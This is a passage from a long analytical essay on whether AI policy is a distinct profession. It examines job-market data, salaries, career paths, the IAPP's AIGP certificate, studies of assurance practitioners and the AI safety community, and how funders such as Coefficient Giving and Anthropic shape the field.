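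That number is about 200 times McAleese's estimate for non-technical work on AI safety, but the two are compatible because they count different things. Wiese and colleagues count every advert that asks for the skill, even if the job is mainly something else. A bank's advert for a data scientist who can also check a lending model for bias would probably count. Their article covers the skills that organisations, from hospitals to factories, need to adopt and oversee AI. It is good evidence of a large market for organisational AI governance, but not of one for AI policy.

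The other sources count AI policy jobs as part of a broader category. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) also uses Lightcast's data and counts an advert as an AI job if it lists at least one AI-related skill, so its percentage includes both engineers and ethics specialists. Effective Altruism's *opportunities board* comes closer to isolating AI policy jobs, but its 171 listings under "AI safety & policy" do not separate safety from policy, and the board includes courses, contests and volunteering as well as jobs.

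Official statistics don't identify AI policy workers either, because the US Standard Occupational Classification, which dates from 2018, has no code for them. It would probably place an institute's researcher among political scientists or economists, and it puts lobbyists with public relations specialists. The missing code is weak evidence against AI policy being a distinct occupation, because the classification is older than most of the jobs. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* uses job adverts and worker profiles that Lightcast has matched to federal occupational categories, but it is about the people who develop AI.

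A useful study would collect a year's job adverts from the research institutes, the AI companies' policy teams and the government AI offices, and compare the titles, duties and required experience. If GovAI, OpenAI and the European AI Office wanted much the same things from researchers, the case for an occupation would be considerably stronger. The study would still miss some people who work on AI policy under other job titles. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than that technology. Officials at these bodies may spend much of the week on AI while employed as telecoms regulators or data protection officers.

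### Pay

The best-known salary figures come from the IAPP, an international association for privacy professionals that has expanded into AI governance. More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered its survey in March and April 2025. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, give these medians:

| Area of work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
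| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |

People with both responsibilities earned the most, which fits the mixed jobs in Yener and colleagues' adverts. Their higher pay may just reflect seniority, since a head of department tends to have more areas to look after than a junior analyst. The summary sheet for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) gives a higher figure, an average base salary of $190,000, but it covers only legal and compliance staff in AI governance, who are a well-paid group.

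The association surveyed its own community, and at least 77% of respondents held one of its certificates, so they are not a random sample even of people working in organisational AI governance. Their pay depends heavily on where they live. The summary sheet also gives $190,000 for North America, compared with $112,000 for Europe.

GovAI's Washington stipend works out at $84,000 a year and the basic IAPS stipend at $72,000, but both are for trainees. The UK AI Security Institute's programme managers earn more, largely because of the technical allowance. These amounts are not a guide to pay across AI policy, because they seem to depend more on the kind of employer and on technical skill than on any going rate for the field. An experienced lawyer from a large firm would probably have to take a pay cut to join an institute, and a junior civil servant might get a rise.

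### Careers across institutes, companies and government

Some people have moved between all three kinds of employer without leaving AI policy. Jade Leung went from Oxford to OpenAI and then to the AI Security Institute, and is now also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder and still a listed affiliate, is now senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Helen Toner also stayed in AI policy when changing employers, and Miles Brundage planned to do the same.

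People can also advance within at least one institute. GovAI takes people as fellows for three months and as research scholars for a year, and keeps some scholars on as research fellows. In 2025 it gave three former scholars more permanent posts. One of them, John Halstead, has since taken charge of the team that studies how people could misuse AI. Other scholars left that year for the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI also lends staff to the British government's technology department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so that researchers can try government work before committing to it.

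People also leave AI policy. Luca Righetti, who started the team that Halstead now leads, moved to more practical work in biosecurity. Sumaya Nur Adan wrote about the international network of AI safety institutes as an IAPS fellow, then co-founded an organisation on AI security and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. It may not be clear for several years whether Adan has left AI policy or is preparing for a more technical part of it.

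These examples come mostly from staff pages and lists of successful alumni. An institute has more reason to publicise a fellow who went to the White House than one who went back to tax law. The examples show that a career within AI policy is possible, but not how common it is.

### An occupation or a topic

If people move from one AI policy job to another, that suggests AI policy is an occupation. If they come from law, lobbying or engineering and later go back, it looks more like a topic that other occupations work on. Departures are more informative than arrivals, particularly when people have been in AI policy long enough to have a real choice between staying and leaving. Arrivals are weaker evidence because a distinct occupation can begin with people from other fields. The first computer programmers included many mathematicians, and nobody now regards programming as a topic within mathematics.

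The only figure on departures comes from GovAI, and it is ambiguous. At most 40% of its alumni were outside a longer-term AI governance job after a year, and some of those were studying or in temporary posts that could lead back to one. That is fewer departures than one would expect if people worked in AI policy only briefly before returning to other careers, but GovAI alumni are the people most likely to stay. The pattern is probably different for federal chief AI officers and company lobbyists.

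Many people in AI policy keep the subject but change occupation when they move, whereas an accountant who leaves a bank for a hospital changes the subject and keeps the occupation. Leung, for example, went from academic research to a company and then to running the technical side of a government laboratory. These moves are strong evidence that AI policy is a field, in which employers know one another and value the same experience. They are weaker evidence that it is an occupation because, unlike lawyers, these people have no common qualification to take with them.

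The case that AI policy is a distinct occupation is strongest for researchers and advisers who work on advanced AI. They have a recognisable junior post, the fellowship, as well as several employers who want similar work and at least a few steps of promotion. The case is weakest for lobbyists and support staff, whose skills and prospects depend on older occupations. GovAI has now built its first full database of what its alumni did next. If it published how many were still in AI policy after five years, and what the others were doing, those figures could provide better evidence than a list of well-known names.

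## Certificates, professional bodies and legal recognition

A fellowship at GovAI or IAPS does not confer a formal qualification. People from privacy, auditing and corporate ethics have tried hardest to create one for work on AI. They have written syllabuses, set examinations, founded associations and asked lawmakers to recognise their members, much as the occupations in Wilensky's study did. Almost all of this activity concerns organisational AI governance or AI assurance (measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system or its developer is).

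### The AIGP certificate

The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, sells a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). It launched the training in 2023 and the examination in 2024. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the syllabus into four parts:

- Foundations: what AI is, why it needs governance, and how an organisation sets its expectations and procedures.
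- Law and standards: how privacy law and other existing laws apply to AI, what the new AI laws require, and which industry standards matter.
- Development: how to govern a system's design, training data, testing and release.
- Deployment: how to decide whether to use a system, assess it and monitor it.

Candidates for the IAPP's AIGP certificate have three hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them about case studies. One sample question asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the correct answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. There are no entry requirements, according to *What Is AIGP*, a guide from Training Camp, a company that sells training.

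Training Camp's *AIGP Certification* lists the exam at $649 for IAPP members and $799 for everyone else. Holders need 20 credits of continuing education a year. They also pay $250 every two years, unless they join the IAPP for $295 a year. A non-member spends $1,049 over the first two years, excluding training.

A lawyer could prepare for the IAPP's AIGP examination in about a working week. It tests what people can learn from books, not the tacit skill that Wilensky thought they acquire under supervision. This is reasonable if the certificate supplements another occupation, as the IAPP seems to intend. The *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists compliance staff, risk managers, lawyers, data scientists and project managers among the people the certificate is for.

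By March 2024 more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, according to the IAPP. Casovan, Brown and Ibeji later reported in *AI governance professionals* that the training had been sold 10,000 times. Neither figure shows how many people hold the certificate, since some buyers never take the examination and some candidates study on their own. White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* counts all the association's credentials, most of which concern privacy. Tobey's was in Canadian privacy law, and she already had four others, so the number of people with an IAPP certificate must be well below 100,000.

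In the IAPP's salary survey, AIGP holders earned 26% more than respondents with no certificate. The certificate may not be the reason, because holders are more likely to work on AI governance, which pays better than privacy, and employers may be more willing to pay the fee for senior staff. There is little sign that employers require the certificate, since only 16 of the 1,143 privacy job adverts in Yener and colleagues' sample mentioned it.

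The IAPP's competitors include ISACA, which certifies information systems auditors and security managers. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA plans to launch its own AI governance certificate in early 2027. ISACA already offers credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. Its chief strategy officer described the new certificate as "an umbrella" over professions from cybersecurity to audit and risk. On that description, AI governance is something that several existing professions need to know about.

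In September 2026, more than two years after the first examination, the IAPP published a framework to define who AI governance professionals are. According to Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the IAPP collected public job profiles from January to July and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan writes that the rules of the field are "still in flux". The IAPP had a syllabus from the beginning, but it started selling the credential before it had worked out which jobs the credential was for. On Wilensky's account, that order suggests an ambitious occupation more than a mature one.

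### The IAPP and Credo AI survey

The IAPP also produces much of the evidence that employers need AI governance staff. In its 2025 report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. Both publishers benefit if companies believe they should do this work. The figure could still be right, but the sample and the question need checking.

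The figure in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) comes from the IAPP's annual governance survey, which ran in spring 2024. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered. It had 25 questions on AI governance, including whether the organisation was confident of complying with the EU's AI Act and whether its budget was adequate. Seven companies also provided case studies.

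The 77% comes from answers to "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" A company could say yes if it had a team of twenty or if one lawyer had started reading the AI Act. Having an AI governance committee is a stricter measure, and the summary sheet for IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) reports that only 39% had one.

The respondents' employers were probably unusual too. Between 85% and 90% of the organisations that used AI were working on its governance, compared with 30% of those not yet using it. The overall figure was 77%, so roughly four fifths of the organisations must already have been using AI. Even with a broad definition of AI, that was a far higher share than among businesses in general in early 2024. The IAPP had sent the previous year's survey to its own members, and members of a privacy association tend to work for employers that take compliance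 seriously.

About 98% of organisations in the survey expected to need more people for AI governance, and on average they expected to give the work to 9.8 people within a year. Only 8% were recruiting. Some may have planned to recruit later, but the gap suggests that most meant to add AI to the duties of existing staff. The division of responsibility also supports this interpretation. Privacy teams had the main responsibility at 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams at another 22%, and IT departments at 17%.

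LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* found that 33% of respondents named a lack of professional training and certification as a key challenge. The report then points readers to the IAPP's own training and certification. The IAPP may be meeting a real need when it asks its members whether they want more training and then sells it to them, but the survey cannot establish that the training makes anyone better at the job.

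### The privacy precedent

The IAPP expects AI governance to develop as privacy did. In an essay on the need for a profession, the IAPP says privacy work was already growing quickly before regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people, and that demand then grew much faster than the association had prepared for. It predicts that employers will soon need hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals.

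The IAPP is referring to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 37 requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. Employers must choose the officer for professional qualities, in particular "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices". The GDPR does not require the officer to hold a certificate, but employers have a reason to look for one, because they must find an expert and may have to defend their choice to a regulator.

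The GDPR also bars employers from telling a data protection officer how to carry out the tasks the law assigns, or dismissing the officer for doing them. The officer reports to the highest level of management. Few occupations outside medicine, law and auditing have this kind of legal support.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This is the Act's nearest equivalent to an AI officer, a role it does not create. A hospital could give the task to a radiologist who works with the system, and a bank could give it to a loan manager. The duty applies to a particular system, and the best person for it will often be someone who knows medicine or lending.

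| Role | Who must have one | Required expertise | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer (GDPR) | Public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale | Data protection law and practice | No instructions on the officer's tasks, no dismissal for doing them |
| Human overseer (AI Act) | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Competence and training to oversee the system | Authority and support, but no rule against dismissal |
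| Bias auditor (New York City) | Employers that use automated hiring tools | No set qualification | The auditor must be independent of the employer and the tool's developer |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, but anyone sufficiently independent can do them. The EU's AI Act requires more of "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. They must employ staff with relevant knowledge and experience, although the Act does not specify a qualification. American federal agencies must name chief AI officers, but private companies need not.

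The precedent therefore seems weaker than the IAPP suggests. In its essay, which discusses only drafts of the AI Act, the IAPP hopes that lawmakers will recognise the profession. The final Act gives employers duties that will create work, but it lets them divide that work among lawyers, engineers and managers. The GDPR, by contrast, made many employers appoint a named expert. Many companies already have a data protection officer, who is a natural choice for the new tasks. If lawmakers later require an AI officer, demand for the AIGP or its competitors could rise quickly.

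### What assurance practitioners agree on

AI assurance has a better claim to be a profession than general compliance work, because its practitioners make judgements that other people rely on. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, evaluate models, write technical standards, or train and certify others. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, ran the study jointly.

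The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance work needs technical knowledge, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They doubted that one person could be expert in all three and preferred teams of specialists. They disagreed on how to apply this knowledge. People with experience of financial services thought "audit" should have a precise meaning, including who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad result. Others found it convenient to use the word for any work they sold to clients.

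The skills needed also depend on the type of system. An auditor who checks a conventional hiring tool for bias can use fairly well-established methods. Someone who tests a general-purpose model has to devise prompts that reveal what it can do, and may need to know about biological weapons. One interviewee thought 80% of the methods for evaluating AI agents did not overlap with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, an employer would learn very little from a single certificate in AI assurance.

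New York's law illustrates how an auditor can meet a standard without learning much about the system. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. An interviewee objected that this measure ignores accuracy. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to 1 but be useless to the employer. People need special expertise to decide whether the ratio is the right measure, but not to calculate it.

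Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certifying practitioners or accrediting their firms, which means having an official body recognise the firms as competent to do assessments. They disagreed about who should do it, and many suggested their own organisation. This resembles the competition between groups for control of work that Abbott describes. The interviewees generally wanted some backing from government or a national accreditation body.

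Some were less enthusiastic about certificates, and one said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that if experienced people don't get a certificate, having one could suggest that its holder is new to the work. It could also go out of date when the technology or the law changes. They recommend separate tracks for different skills, which practitioners could add over time, instead of one general qualification.

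Fifteen interviews are too few to measure how common any of these opinions is. Several interviewees also had a stake in certification, but that makes their disagreement more convincing, because they had good reason to describe a recognised profession and still could not agree on what its members should be able to do.

### Responsible AI staff in British companies

techUK, the British technology trade association, found a similar lack of agreement among people who do responsible AI work inside companies. The title of techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) treats the profession as something that already exists, while its subtitle, "A Field in Formation", is more cautious. techUK based the study on existing literature and discussions with practitioners, but does not say how many it spoke to or how it chose them. The study is therefore better as a description of the work than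 as a measure of it.

Chief ethics officers, heads of AI ethics, responsible AI leads and others in similar jobs write internal rules, review systems for bias, train colleagues and advise senior managers. Much of their work is coordination, because nobody expects one person to understand the law, the software and the business equally well. Large companies tend to create specialised posts, while smaller ones add the work to an existing job.

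techUK identifies three gaps. Companies do not agree on what these people should do, where they belong in the organisation or how much authority they should have. There is no structured career path, and people arrive from philosophy, law, computer science, compliance and elsewhere. Nor is there a standard set of skills, so an employer cannot easily tell which credentials indicate real expertise. techUK lists nine short courses and certificates that take between 6 and 30 hours, alongside six British master's degrees that take between 10 and 22 months. These are very different amounts of preparation for what is supposed to be one profession.

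Nobody has settled which professional body should be in charge. techUK mentions five candidates, including BCS (the British computing institute) and IEEE (an engineering association). It also considers making AI governance a branch of cybersecurity by adding it to the UK Cyber Security Council's career framework. These proposals would quickly give practitioners a professional body to belong to, but most would make them members of an older profession.

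techUK compares responsible AI to privacy work 20 years ago and expects clearer careers to develop. The comparison is fair as a description of how people enter the work. As a forecast it depends on a cause like the GDPR's data protection officer, and British law has not created an equivalent post for AI.

### Whether this evidence applies to AI policy

The certificates and studies show that organisational AI governance and assurance are becoming more professional, though unevenly. There is little evidence that people who work on public rules need the same knowledge, or that their employers value the same credentials, so this conclusion cannot be extended to AI policy.

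GovAI chooses its fellows largely for general ability, OpenAI chose its state lobbyists for political experience, and NIST wanted technical skill. None of these employers would learn much about a candidate from the AIGP certificate. American federal lobbyists often have to register, but they do not have to pass a test.

The AIGP syllabus covers what existing laws require and how an organisation can comply with them. This would help a newcomer learn the main terms and the structure of the AI Act, but a policy researcher has to work out whether a law is good, what it would cost and what should replace it.

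The IAPP's new framework lists "policy" as one of eight types of work, but in a company the word often means internal rules on what staff may do rather than public policy. The IAPP designed the framework partly to find out where AI governance work sits within organisations. Even if the category includes some government affairs staff, including a job in the framework does not mean employers will require a credential for it.

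The studies of assurance apply more directly to evaluators at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute than to other people in AI policy. Groves and colleagues' interviewees, some of whom do similar work outside government, disagreed about methods and competence. This is evidence that model evaluation, probably the most technical part of AI policy, does not yet have a professional standard either.

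### Arguments for and against a credential in policy work

One could still argue for a credential in AI policy. A legislator who hears from three advisers on AI may be unable to tell which one understands how developers train and test models, and currently has to judge them by employer, university or reputation. An examination would give direct evidence of basic knowledge. It might also help people without the right contacts, since a test that anyone can sit at home is easier to enter than a fellowship with more than 200 applicants for each place. If a professional body could withdraw the credential, it would have some power over members who misrepresented evidence.

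These benefits depend on what the examination covers. If it covered only questions that every school of AI policy would answer the same way, such as what is in Article 51 of the AI Act, it would certify only background knowledge, even though many of the policy mistakes that matter most are errors of judgement.

The main objection to a credential is that it would narrow both entry and debate. Whoever wrote the syllabus would have to decide how much of the AI safety and AI ethics reading lists to include. Officials might then give less weight to a trade unionist or a disability campaigner who had useful evidence about an AI system but no certificate. techUK similarly warns that rigid requirements for responsible AI work could exclude people from unusual backgrounds, that fees would favour those who can afford them, and that ethical questions could turn into procedural checklists.

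The objection is stronger for policy than for assurance. A company that hires an incompetent auditor may release a harmful system because it trusts the audit, which is a reason to keep incompetent auditors out. A legislator who receives bad advice can also hear from critics of that advice, and in a democracy people are entitled to argue about public rules without proving that they are experts.

A certificate for particular tasks would be easier to defend than one for AI policy as a whole. Governments could require it of people who test models for dangerous abilities on a regulator's behalf, or who certify a developer's estimate of training compute. A second examiner can check the results of those tasks, and a mistake could lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model. But the people who qualified would probably be engineers and auditors, and most of the researchers, lobbyists and officials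 who now work on AI policy would keep working without it.

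## Funding, independence and shared ethical rules

A professional credential matters most when it can be revoked. A doctor who hides a drug's side effects to please its manufacturer can lose the right to practise, regardless of what their employer wanted. Nobody can bar people from AI policy work in this way, so their freedom to give unwelcome answers depends on the beliefs they share with colleagues and the terms set by whoever pays them.

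### The AI safety epistemic community

The best case for a shared ethic comes from research on people who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, argues that these people form a single epistemic community. Shazeda Ahmed wrote it with four colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy. One of them, Amy Winecoff, later co-wrote the study of assurance practitioners.

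According to Ahmed and colleagues, several overlapping communities merged into this one. Their members were interested in effective altruism, in longtermism (the view that the welfare of future generations should count heavily in today's decisions) or in threats to humanity's survival. The paper examines four activities that hold the merged community together:

- Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers and steer them towards jobs the community considers useful.
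- Forecasting produces estimates of how AI will develop and how soon.
- Safety research turns the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions reward people for working on those problems.

Funding also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt, but the community survived, so it did not depend on him.

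Ahmed and colleagues give good reasons to think that these activities reinforce one another. They did not try to measure how many people in AI policy share the beliefs, and they mostly left out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers. They also define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, by shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whereas Haas's definition requires a common policy enterprise. The community is divided on that point, since some members build advanced models at Anthropic and others want the company to stop.

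A second study, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), examines how effective altruists came to be treated as experts. It compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. The AI part draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 in the San Francisco area and three English cities, plus 15 later ones. The study found that in all three areas, effective altruists used their own rankings and estimates to challenge established experts, while often admitting that the numbers were shaky.

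AI safety had few established experts to challenge. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety group. He knew little about AI research and noticed that few people who should have known more than he did endorsed the group. Open Philanthropy changed its mind in 2015 after informal talks with researchers and investors who had warned about AI's risks. By then Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field was the obvious source of expertise on these risks. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

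A foundation can ask other cardiologists whether a cardiologist is competent, but Open Philanthropy had to decide for itself who the experts on AI risk were. It then paid many of them. That was probably reasonable in 2015, when the alternative was to wait for a discipline to appear, but it meant the funder helped choose the peers who might later have checked its judgement.

The interviews also show that money can discourage work on AI safety. One computer science professor avoided the subject for fear of losing research funding and being unable to support students. A graduate student who had doubted the technical arguments took it up after thinking about the moral value of future people. The student's reason is what Haas would expect of a member of an epistemic community.

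### Which parts of AI policy fit

Both studies describe GovAI, IAPS and the training programmes around them fairly well, but they describe other parts of AI policy poorly, even where the funder is the same. CSET shares that funder, yet an analyst there who tracks Chinese military contracts need not hold any view on humanity's long-term survival. The AI Now Institute starts from concerns about civil rights and corporate power, and the divide between safety and ethics papers suggests that a separate group of people shares those concerns. A company's lobbyists may believe in its mission, but the company would expect the same work from them if they did not.

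Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares membership of the safety community to being a progressive or a conservative, because it depends on shared concerns and involves no formal steps. Frazier argues that the community is hard to dismiss as insular, since it includes people from many countries and disciplines, some of whom build AI for a living. But varied backgrounds do not rule out insularity, because a lawyer and a computer scientist can hold identical views on AI risk, and by Frazier's own account shared views make them members.

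The community's ethic also concerns outcomes more than conduct. It gives people a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it isn't enough to determine what a researcher should do after finding that a favoured regulation doesn't work. Professional codes exist largely to guide conduct in such situations.

### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, remains the dominant funder. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including just over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, therefore supplied roughly four fifths of the money.

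Spending on AI has risen quickly. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The online publication Transformer had earlier counted much less, $205 million since the start of 2024, perhaps because it covered only grants that were already public.

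These totals are a poor measure of money for AI policy. The largest single grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for technical alignment research. Epoch AI, whose data on the pace of AI progress is useful to policy researchers, received $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also runs a call for work on AI governance, and its listed interests include the pros and cons of policy options and summaries of existing research. According to *Request for Proposals*, a listing of that call, projects should help mitigate catastrophic risks, and grants are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grant at the top of that range would have covered about a sixth of GovAI's spending in 2025.

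A call like this influences research without anyone dictating a conclusion. Someone who wants to study welfare software has to find another funder, and an institute on a two-year grant soon has to apply for another. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and a mathematician planning a safety institute got $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is useful if advanced AI is close, but it leaves less time for outside opinions on the quality of the work.

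Civil rights groups rely on other foundations, which give much less. Humanity AI, a fund that pools money from several foundations, included twelve groups in its first awards and gave them $500,000 each, according to a blog post by Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. The recipients included AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The post warns that pooling can hurt applicants, because one unfavourable reading can amount to ten rejections. European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. Funding is therefore concentrated outside the safety community too, although the safety community's main funder is far richer.

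AI companies and their founders may soon have more to give than any of these. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make large donations to non-profits. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion after it went public in November, which would make the shares worth about $75 billion. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

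Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI policy institutes. Anthropic says that none of the equity in its fund will pay for lobbying or political giving. That rule would allow the fund to support policy research and training fellowships, including at institutes that study the company. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic would choose which of these institutes to support. An institute could refuse the money, as AI Now refuses money from all companies, but that would be harder if rivals accepted it and hired the best researchers.

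### Accusations of influence

Critics of the safety community think its donors are already buying influence. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex", according to Fortune (2025). He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make AI law for the whole country. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn the public about AI.

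The earlier Washington Examiner article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* shows the kind of evidence that can support such a case. It examines the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg, the Guardian and elsewhere. The center's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, and its intake grew from seven fellows in 2024, including Frazier, to 16 in 2025. The newspaper read the 2025 group's articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects.

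Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre keeps strict editorial independence from its donors and gives fellows and their newsrooms complete autonomy. When the fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

The article counts topics, which is weak evidence of a donor's influence. Most reporters who cover AI write about its risks and regulation, and the newspaper offered no comparison with reporters Tarbell does not fund. The Tarbell-funded articles also covered deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which worry many people who have never heard of effective altruism. The complaint would be better if it focused on how many such reporters a donor funds, as with Horizon's congressional fellows.

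The claim about Anthropic needs separate evidence, because an "ally" may be an investor, a friend or somebody who supports the same bill. Moskovitz was an early investor and a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to a New York Times report partly reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and Tuna transferred their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. On the day the company went public, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

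The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, went further. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the day before the flotation, it announced that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger. A community that spoke for Anthropic would be unlikely to do this.

But public criticism does not remove a financial interest. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit that received the shares. If it still holds them, a rise in Anthropic's value could increase the money available to groups whose proposals affect the company. People also move between funder and company. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) in a personal capacity but showed it to both organisations'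 communications staff before publishing it.

Election money makes all of this harder for outsiders to judge. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few leading individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Not all such donors wanted less regulation. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reports a gift from Dario Amodei to a campaign group that favours safeguards. None of this money pays for research, but a legislator who sees the same donors funding both candidates and institutes has some reason to be suspicious of the institutes.

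### The argument that AI safety is insular

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* accepts that safety researchers are sincere but argues that they have cut themselves off from people who might correct them. Universities were slow, had too little computing power and long regarded the subject as fringe. AI companies had the computing power but began to restrict what their staff could publish. Researchers therefore built their own non-profits, training programmes and online forums, and a small circle of donors paid for much of this.

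The result is a community whose members work, live and socialise together. The article mentions a senior safety official at the American government's testing centre who is married to an AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. It reports that people mostly handle such ties in good faith, but that groupthink can be mistaken for truth when funders and researchers share a handful of buildings. As a warning, it cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI systems with research on ape language from 50 years ago, and argues that researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into its behaviour.

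Defenders reply that the usual remedy, peer review, works badly in computer science. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Overworked reviewers have started passing papers to ChatGPT. A reader commenting on Transformer agreed with the article and added that safety researchers communicate badly when they do address the public.

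The community has one form of peer control. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, an author must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. That is stricter than anything in AI policy, where a person needs only an employer. But the forum only controls who may post on it, and can't stop anybody from doing research or advising a minister.

Most of this evidence concerns technical research, and policy proposals probably reach hostile readers sooner. A proposal to license advanced models goes to committee staff, rival institutes and lobbyists who want it to fail. Their scrutiny should catch many bad proposals, but it differs from professional discipline because the critics have their own interests and no duty to be fair, and because an adviser who misleads people loses only their reputation.

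Transformer, which is published by the Tarbell Center and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, ran a long criticism of the network that Coefficient Giving funds and disclosed the connection in the article. This is a small piece of evidence for its editorial independence, though a single case cannot rule out influence on other stories.

### What written rules require

Transformer also has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules in this part of the field. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* gives funders no say in what it publishes. Reporters may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. The rules don't require disclosure of friendships, which matters because Transformer itself says that funders and researchers in this community are often friends.

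Such rules are easiest to compare by asking whom they bind.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's editorial standards | Its staff, with looser terms for freelance reporters | No shares in companies they cover, no gifts worth more than about $50, disclosure of financial and romantic ties | Transformer |
| AI Now's funding policy | The institute | No money from companies | AI Now |
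| Rules for embedded assessments at OpenAI | Outside organisations that test its models | Terms on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication | OpenAI |
| Civil Service Code | British civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute | Honest and impartial advice that does not ignore inconvenient facts | The British government, under an Act of Parliament |
| Rules of legal conduct | Every lawyer licensed in an American state | Loyalty to the client, but no false statements to a court | State authorities, mostly following the American Bar Association's model |

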